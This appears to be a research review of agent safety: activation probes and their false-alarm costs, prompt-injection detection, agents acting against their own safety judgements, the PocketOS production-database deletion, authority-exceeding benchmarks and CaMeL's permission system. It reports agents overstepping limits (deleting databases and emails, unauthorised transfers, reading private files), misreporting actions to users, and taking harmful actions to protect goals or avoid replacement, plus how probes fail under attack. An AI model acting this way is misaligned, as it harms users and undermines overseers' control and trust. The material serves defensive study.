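TACIT's best version led AgentDoG by 24 points on familiar benchmarks but by less than 5 on unfamiliar ones. On TraceSafe its score fell from 86.5 to 48.3, which is about chance. The larger lead therefore seems to come mostly from learning how each benchmark's unsafe runs differ from its safe ones. In support of this, Qwen3-4B scored about 84 when Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the whole model on the same examples to write "safe" or "unsafe". With the right examples, a model's output can flag unsafe runs nearly as well as its activations can. TACIT still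 takes much less compute to train, and it took about 40 milliseconds per trajectory, against 215 for Qwen3Guard.

TACIT scores complete trajectories, so if an agent deletes the only copy of some passwords, the alarm comes after the deletion. It could stop further actions, but it can't prevent that one. A harness could instead run TACIT on the unfinished transcript after every proposed call, and the 40-millisecond delay would be tolerable. However, Jiao and Anderson didn't measure how accurate TACIT would be without later evidence, such as a tool's confirmation that the files were deleted.

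### Detecting an attack and predicting the response

Other researchers have tested earlier warnings, mainly for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or other material that the agent reads through a tool. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an attack, using activations from just before the model began each turn. They tested the probes on eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in the probes' training data. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98.

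An agent may read malicious instructions without following them. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) examined the difference between reading such instructions and acting on them in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Qwen2.5-7B made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the 240 attacked office cases and a safe one in the other 99. Another 40 cases contained no attack. A probe trained to distinguish unsafe cases from all others flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the call. It also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent resisted the attack and 18 of the 40 cases without an attack.

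Sinha then retrained probes only on attacked cases, so they could not separate the two groups by detecting an attack. The best probe predicted the unsafe call before the model wrote it, with an AUROC of 0.853. A simple classifier using the words and word pairs in the agent's prompt scored 0.855. Reading activations therefore gave no advantage in this test, although the signal arrived in time to act on. When asked to forecast its own next action, the model scored only 0.615. The trajectories had just three steps, so the result is weak evidence about warnings in longer tasks.

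A probe that detects only the presence of an attack can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. When their probe detected an attack, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. On a difficult part of AgentDojo, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. An unnecessary warning adds some reasoning, whereas an unnecessary block could stop the task. This is the only one of these probe experiments that shows a reduction in harmful actions. The method wouldn't help with an agent that deletes a backup on its own initiative, because there is no injected text to detect.

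### Probes trained without attacks

A developer may have many ordinary runs to train probes on but few examples of attacks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tests probes trained on ordinary AgentDojo runs under three types of attack. It compares them with rerun agreement and with scores based on token probabilities in each tool call, such as average entropy.

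Under an attack called system override, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.431, which is worse than guessing, while entropy had 0.758. The probe had scored 0.695 on ordinary runs, so a developer who tested it only on those would have had no reason to expect this failure.

Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve combinations of model and condition, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. Bhandari and Lingthep tested only three models, with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters. They read the probe before the model wrote the call but computed entropy over the finished call, so the entropy score was based on more information. They also read the probe from the last layer, whereas Yeats and colleagues got better results from another layer.

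The study's labels recorded whether each call matched the benchmark's reference, so a harmless search with the wrong keywords and a malicious payment both counted as errors. The study therefore shows that a probe for mistakes can fail under attack, and that entropy may detect mistakes better under attack than it did in customer-service tests without attackers. It doesn't show which of the two detects harmful actions better. The tests also used stored runs, so neither detector stopped any actions.

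### How false alarms add up

An agent takes many actions in one task, and each gives a detector another chance to raise a false alarm. If the detector flags 5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe actions is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 40% of safe ten-action tasks and 64% of safe twenty-action tasks. Real errors are rarely independent, because consecutive actions share most of their context. For ten-action tasks, the share interrupted could range from 5%, if the detector always flagged either all ten actions or none, to 50%, if it never flagged two actions in the same task.

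The rarity of harmful actions adds a separate problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It correctly flags 8 harmful actions and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Its alarms are therefore right about

$$\frac{8}{8 + 0.05 \times 990} \approx 14\%$$

of the time. A person who reviews the alarms will find six safe actions for every harmful one and may start approving them without much thought. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

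### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss every unsafe run if its threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms low. Suppose every unsafe run scores 0.6, while 92% of safe runs score 0.2 and the other 8% score 0.9. A random unsafe run then outranks a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But keeping false alarms to at most 5% of safe runs requires a threshold of at least 0.9, which is above every unsafe run's score.

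*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B as it worked on AgentDojo tasks with attacks hidden in tool results. The probes used the model's activations at its first turn after receiving the malicious text to predict whether it would carry out the attack. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. But at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

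The gap arises partly because the test scored whole cases, while the AUROC compared single attempts across all possible thresholds. The agent attempted each case ten times, as a system that retries its tasks might. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt at a case crossed the threshold, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts could count towards both totals. If ten attempts were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of cases would mean flagging only about 0.5% of safe attempts.

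The probe with no detections was a secondary one. For the main test, Gao had chosen in advance a probe that used only the last token of the prompt. The table compares both probes with a detector that used only visible information, such as the text of the run and another model's forecasts.

| Detector | Caught at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
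|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over the prompt | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Main probe, last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Visible information | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |

At the 10% setting, the main probe caught about half of the unsafe cases, but its false-alarm rate was 19%. Gao had chosen the threshold on a separate set of cases, and safe runs evidently scored higher in the test. A threshold that works on one set of tasks may therefore produce far more false alarms on another.

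Gao warns that the test had too few positive cases. The plan required at least 40, but there were only 38, so the paper labels the result "support-insufficient". The shortfall is small, and the probe is still unlikely to be a good detector, because one that caught 10% of such cases would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time. But the test covers only one small model and one type of attack, so it can't show how well probes work in general. The use of ten attempts per case also matters. In a later check with one attempt per case, the detector based on visible information caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 in the main test.

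Probes did better on other problems in the same audit. Combined with visible information, they caught 64% of high-stakes messages and 72% of upcoming refusals at the 5% false-alarm setting, with actual false-alarm rates below 3%. On a fourth benchmark, Gao declined to set a threshold because there were only 23 independent groups of safe tasks for choosing it. Being 95% sure that false alarms stay below 5% takes at least 59 safe cases, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. A smaller sample is too likely to have missed the high-scoring safe cases.

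### Probes in Gemini

Despite these difficulties, Google DeepMind has deployed probes in versions of Gemini available to users, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed that deployment. The probes check users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. They don't evaluate an agent's actions, so their success is only indirect evidence about agents.

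When setting the threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks.

A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it can miss a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 malicious tokens score 10 and the other 99,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as with no attack. The basic probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, and the same problem would affect agents with long trajectories. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but any token can then trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed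 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also describes a way to reduce errors without running a second language model on every prompt. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends prompts with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the estimates were very uncertain.

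A similar arrangement could help with rare harmful actions. In the example of 1,000 actions, a second classifier that reads the action's text would have to check only the 58 or so that the probe flagged. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, about 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The two harmful actions that the probe missed would still go unchecked. Attackers can exploit such misses. When another model disguised cyberattack requests as parts of a story, the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of them, and Flash on its own missed 21%.

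## Agents that judge an action unsafe and take it anyway

If a probe can find signs of danger in a model's internal states, the model already has some of the information it needs to avoid a harmful action. But an agent asked whether an action is safe may not act on its own answer. In several recent experiments, models often acted inconsistently with what they had said about an action or an answer.

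### Labelling a tool call and choosing one

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in simulated workplace scenarios. Each scenario included a user's task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version, the model labeled a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose among several candidate calls. The main tests used calls that would work but broke the scenario's rules, for example because consent or approval was missing.

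In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly labelled the forbidden call BLOCK but still gave it a higher average per-token probability than the alternatives. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35 scenarios, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. Chen and colleagues compared these probabilities but never ran the calls. The scenarios were also artificial, so these figures don't predict how often a working agent would break a rule.

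A model may take an action it judged unsafe because it no longer represents the danger when it chooses, or because it still has the information but doesn't use it. To test the first explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal states while the models were labelling calls, then applied it to their internal states while they were choosing actions. On types of rule missing from its training data, the probe distinguished forbidden from permitted calls with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the model. These results are for the best layer in each model, but they suggest that much of the information was still there.

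To test the second explanation, the researchers altered the internal states directly. They found one direction of change that pushed the label towards BLOCK and another that pushed the choice away from the forbidden call. A change in the first direction moved the choice less than 4% as far as an equal change in the second. Whatever produces the correct label seems to have little control over the action.

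A written label had much more influence. When Chen and colleagues put "Safety judgment: BLOCK" in the prompt instead of "Safety judgment: ALLOW", all three models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden call. A harness could therefore have the model write a label first, then add it to the prompt. It could also refuse to run any call labelled BLOCK, which wouldn't depend on the model's preference. Either method would hold up ordinary work if the model mislabelled permitted calls.

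### Penalties for wrong answers

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act more cautiously when the penalty for a mistake is larger. They asked models questions under the scoring rule that Subramani and colleagues had used for tool calls. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer and let the model answer or abstain. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above about 0.91 for a penalty of 10, or about 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

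Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100. Their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

The models stated their uncertainty well on only some of the questions. On the science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 6 and 26 percentage points for nine of the ten models. On Humanity's Last Exam it was between 47 and 85 points, similar to the overconfidence of the coding agents. The science questions therefore give the clearest evidence that models don't act on their own confidence estimates. GPT-5-mini's gap on those questions was only 9 points, but at penalties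 of 10 or more it followed the threshold rule in just 16% of its decisions.

Telling a model to use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. The prompt never gave the confidence threshold, so the model would have had to work it out, but a penalty of 100 is an obvious reason for caution.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This raised all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, but every score was still negative, whereas abstaining from every question would have earned 0. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions, and stated confidence did little to identify which ones were worth answering.

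### Warning signs in the middle of a task

Agents' actions can change the outside world, so agents might be more careful than these models, which only answered questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop on the other, which has a single change such as a contradictory record or a failed tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

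The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs. On average, the 17 models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. They held back about as often when the task was to change something (58.5%) as when it was only to report something (61.8%), so like the models in the penalty experiment, they showed little sign of adjusting to the stakes.

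In tasks where the warning sign appeared only in a tool's result, agents that failed to stop had already received that result 74% of the time. They may not all have recognised the warning, but some agents clearly did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had not.

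Agents may more often fail to notice a danger than notice it and act anyway. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with 263 risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The skills came from public marketplaces, and the users' requests were harmless. Across 15 combinations of model and harness, agents did something unsafe in 17% to 53% of runs. They acted without mentioning the risk in 12.6% to 48.7% of runs, and reported the risk but took the unsafe action anyway in 2.3% to 8.0%.

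By these figures, agents reported the risk in 7% to 30% of the unsafe runs, depending on the combination. The share in which they recognized the risk before acting could be higher, because a model may detect a danger without mentioning it, or lower, because the count includes warnings given after the unsafe action. Either way, making agents act on their own warnings would have prevented only a minority of the unsafe runs.

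### Harm in the service of a goal

An agent may also do harm because doing so helps it achieve its goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies situations in which a model can protect a goal only by doing something harmful. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to saving a hundred lives, and the harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. All the experiments used one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

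The model distinguished serious harms from minor ones. Its comparisons of pairs of harms fitted a single scale of severity almost perfectly, and the order was broadly what a person would expect. It was less likely to choose a harmful action when the harm was more severe, and more likely to when the goal was more important. These two factors explained over half of the variation in its choices.

Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into simulated mailboxes. The agent could read messages, take the harmful action or decline the task. They ran each conflict 20 times in each of three environments.

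| What the agent knew at the start | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| Neither, so it had to find the messages itself | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate is low partly because the agent neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of the runs in that environment. When it did one or the other, it took the harmful action about one time in six.

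Asking an agent what it would do can make it look safer than it is. The model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it read a short scenario and described its next step in a sentence, but 73.8% of the time when it had to issue a tool call instead. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that models that follow the rules completely in text may take high-risk actions once they have tools, and that poor understanding of the rules isn't the main reason.

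In another test, the model's stated answer did predict its action. Jaipersaud and Creager asked the model which of the two outcomes it preferred, wrote one answer or the other into the transcript, and then asked it to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% of the time after the refusal. This conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' results than it appears to, because a preference between outcomes is closer to a decision than a judgement about whether the rules allow a call is. Chen and colleagues also found that a written answer strongly influences what follows.

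The study does not measure confidence. Jaipersaud and Creager used token probabilities, but only to determine which outcome the model preferred. A model that leaks a document to avoid being replaced may be quite certain of its choice and correct that the leak will work. A signal designed to detect mistakes would then miss the leak, just as it could miss the deleted password backup.

### An explicit instruction to quit

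A simple instruction can sometimes make an agent stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 risky tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users mean no harm, but their requests leave out important details. A language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools' results and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

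The researchers compared three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The third said it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, but not if it could safely gather that information first. A researcher who didn't know about ToolEmu wrote the third prompt, so it wasn't tailored to the test.

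Offering the option alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Safety without the instruction | Safety with it | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
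| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. When given the option to quit, the agent noted the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address. When given the explicit instruction, it reasoned that the transfer was irreversible and asked which address to use.

The loss of helpfulness was small, but the average score was only about 1 ("unsatisfactory" in the scoring guide) without any mention of quitting, so it had little room to fall. Every task was also designed to be risky. An agent that quits 72% of such tasks might also quit many ordinary ones, and ToolEmu has no ordinary tasks to test this.

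There appears to be no direct replication on models released in 2026. The nearest test is in *OpenSkillRisk*, where Liu, Hui and colleagues gave four models detailed guidance on recognising dangerous skills. The share of unsafe runs fell by 11 to 21 percentage points when the harness loaded this guidance before the task, but by only 1 to 4 points when the agent could choose whether to load it. The researchers based the guidance on the benchmark's own categories of risk, which probably helped. Agents were also overcautious with 22.5% of a separate set of harmless skills when the harness loaded the guidance, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

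It is hard to tell whether such instructions make agents act on their judgements or only make them notice more risks. The preloaded guidance also raised the share of runs in which agents warned of a danger by 29 to 41 percentage points, so better recognition could explain much of the improvement. In the Bitcoin example, the agent spotted the ambiguity under both prompts, so the instruction does seem to have changed whether it acted on its judgement, but this is only one example. Unlike a permission limit, an instruction also works only if the model complies. For now, when an agent correctly judges an action unsafe, that is a reason for the harness to block the action, because the agent may still take it.

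## Permission limits and the deletion of PocketOS's database

A permission limit applies regardless of what the model predicts or judges, so it can stop an agent that is confident and wrong, or one that ignores its own warning. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Several ordinary limits would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo, but none was in place.

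### The deletion

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the incident in a post on X, which the web hosting company ETC Maryland has reproduced. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found that some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

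The agent needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command, and Railway ran it without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

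The backups seemed to be gone too, because wiping a volume deletes all its backups, according to Railway's documentation. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild those records from payments, calendars and e-mails.

Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which is partly why a task in staging could reach production. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is plausible, but the model produced the explanation afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Nobody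 had asked the agent to delete anything, even in staging.

### Where the accounts disagree

Railway restored all of PocketOS's data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane confirmed this on the Sunday, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Some reports say that PocketOS lost its data for good. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions "significant data loss", and Crane's own post says the same because he wrote it before the recovery.

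The OECD summary and Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) both describe a "30-hour outage", which is also misleading. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting roughly 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and his customers were already working from the old backup, with three months of records missing. ETC Maryland's introduction dates the deletion to 25 April, the day of the post, but Crane's text and the AI Incident Database both give 24 April.

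Crane and Railway disagree about the backups and the token. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy the company restored.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope, the whole account, though he conceded that Railway's setup process made the broad token the easiest to create. Both are partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens could cover an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token could be narrowed to one environment. These scopes restrict where a token works. Among the options Abdelwahab lists, only a login system for outside apps has permissions for particular kinds of action, so Crane may have had no simple way to create a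 token that could only change domains.

Cursor appears to have published no account of the deletion. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either. Tech.co writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls it Railway's code editor, but it belonged to neither company.

### Limits that were missing

Under the security principle of least privilege, each person or program should have only the access its task requires. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion, provided Railway checked which environment the volume belonged to. But Crane had created this token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, so it would have needed access to production, where it could still have deleted the database. To be safe, the token needed a limit on the operations it allowed.

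Separate credentials for staging and production would have prevented the deletion whatever the token allowed. The agent was working in staging and didn't need a production token, so Crane could have kept that token on another machine. A sandbox can provide similar protection on one machine by restricting which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have hidden the token only if the file containing it was outside that folder, and Crane doesn't say whether it was. Blocking connections to Railway would have prevented the deletion wherever the file was, but it would also have blocked any legitimate work that used Railway.

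*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a second layer that, in tools such as Claude Code, compares each command with text patterns and may ask the user for approval. Such patterns can easily miss a deletion like this one. The agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, so a rule that matches `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not have caught it.

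Zhou and colleagues propose a finer kind of limit. Their agent writes a program, and a type checker (software that rejects programs which combine values in forbidden ways) checks it before it runs. To open a file, the program needs a special value that stands for a folder the agent may use. The program can narrow this value to a subfolder but cannot turn it into one for a different folder. The program fails the check if it tries to open the system's password file by giving its location as text, because text isn't a folder value. An agent can also give a helper agent access to just one subfolder, whereas an ordinary sandbox usually fixes the list of folders in advance.

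A delay before deletion would have made the damage easy to undo, though it would not have blocked the command. Railway already had such a delay, and Abdelwahab had described in an earlier post how Railway schedules deletions for a later time. Deletions through the dashboard were delayed by 48 hours, but the API, the interface for software, deleted volumes immediately. Railway knew about the difference, as an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, that the 48-hour window didn't cover the API.

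A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, because he noticed it almost at once, when customers started texting him. Delays can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating deletions and complained to Railway that they weren't working, because the volumes stayed on the list during the 48 hours. An agent could easily misread the list the same way.

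If PocketOS had copied its database every night to a separate account that the agent had no credentials for, it would have lost at most a day of bookings in the deletion. Railway recommends separate copies in its documentation for this reason.

Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet this requirement because an agent can type a name. A code sent to someone's phone would meet it, as long as the agent couldn't read the phone's messages.

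Nobody published a measure of the agent's confidence in the deletion, whether token probabilities, a stated chance of success or a comparison of reruns, so the case can't show whether a runtime signal would have given a warning. The agent later wrote that it had guessed, which is weak evidence that it was uncertain at the time because a model could write the same thing after any disastrous mistake.

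### An instruction to wait

Crane's project had written safety rules. The one the agent quoted to him forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the database through a web request, which violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its exact wording.

A simpler instruction failed two months earlier. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real e-mail account on 23 February. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was on.

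The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. The likely explanation is that Yue's real inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the software condensed the text and lost the instruction. When Yue asked, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is hard to reconcile with the explanation, which is another reason not to treat an agent's confession as a record of what happened.

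Such an instruction is text in the prompt, so the software can drop it and the model can fail to follow it. If the mail service had given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them, the service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the instruction was still in the prompt. Yue could also have revoked the agent's access at the mail service instead of relying on the agent to obey a message.

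Instructions can still make a large difference. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none of the runs with it. But a developer who relies on such statements has to anticipate every boundary, and Crane's rule about git shows how easy it is to miss one.

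### Exceeding authority in 19.2% of runs

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), they collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

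They ran every task in three harnesses with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model did the tasks once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 at high effort (26.6%), both in OpenAI's harness.

The researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had gone wrong before and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the result does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Another language model judged the runs and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100. *SNARE* reports a very similar rate, 19.51%, but from a separate test of coding agents.

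Agents did not show more restraint when they performed better on the tasks. They exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and the rate hardly changed with reasoning effort (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when malicious instructions were planted in the environment (17.6%).

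In another 91 pairs, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it caused direct harm and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents therefore showed little extra caution when the action was directly harmful, and a safeguard that checks only for harm would miss many unauthorised actions.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user a question before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower when the agent asked. The agents chose when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, which a busy person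 might not do.

In one run that resembles the PocketOS incident, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the running programs, searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file. A sandbox limited to the workspace would have prevented the search and the file read.

### How CaMeL enforces permissions

A sandbox cannot detect whether an agent is sending an e-mail at the user's request or because of instructions on a malicious web page. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of information came from and allows or blocks actions accordingly. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about a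 meeting.

The system first passes the request to a "privileged" language model, which never receives the contents of any e-mail. This model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last e-mail, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to it.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it. These labels, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.

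The interpreter extracts the address by calling a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the e-mail but has no tools. The address inherits the e-mail's untrusted label. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that allows or denies the proposed tool call based on the call, its arguments and their labels. In Willison's example, the system sends the message if the user's policies list the address as trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

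If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the privileged model never sees the instruction. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address. Willison's 2023 proposal for the two-model design had no check for this, and CaMeL adds one with its labels and policies.

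### The cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks in its original test on AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as before. Later tests by other groups confirmed the security but found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

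*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) separates the effect of the policies from that of the two-model design. It tests CaMeL and a successor called Randori three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The table combines the paper's two categories of attack.

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
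| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

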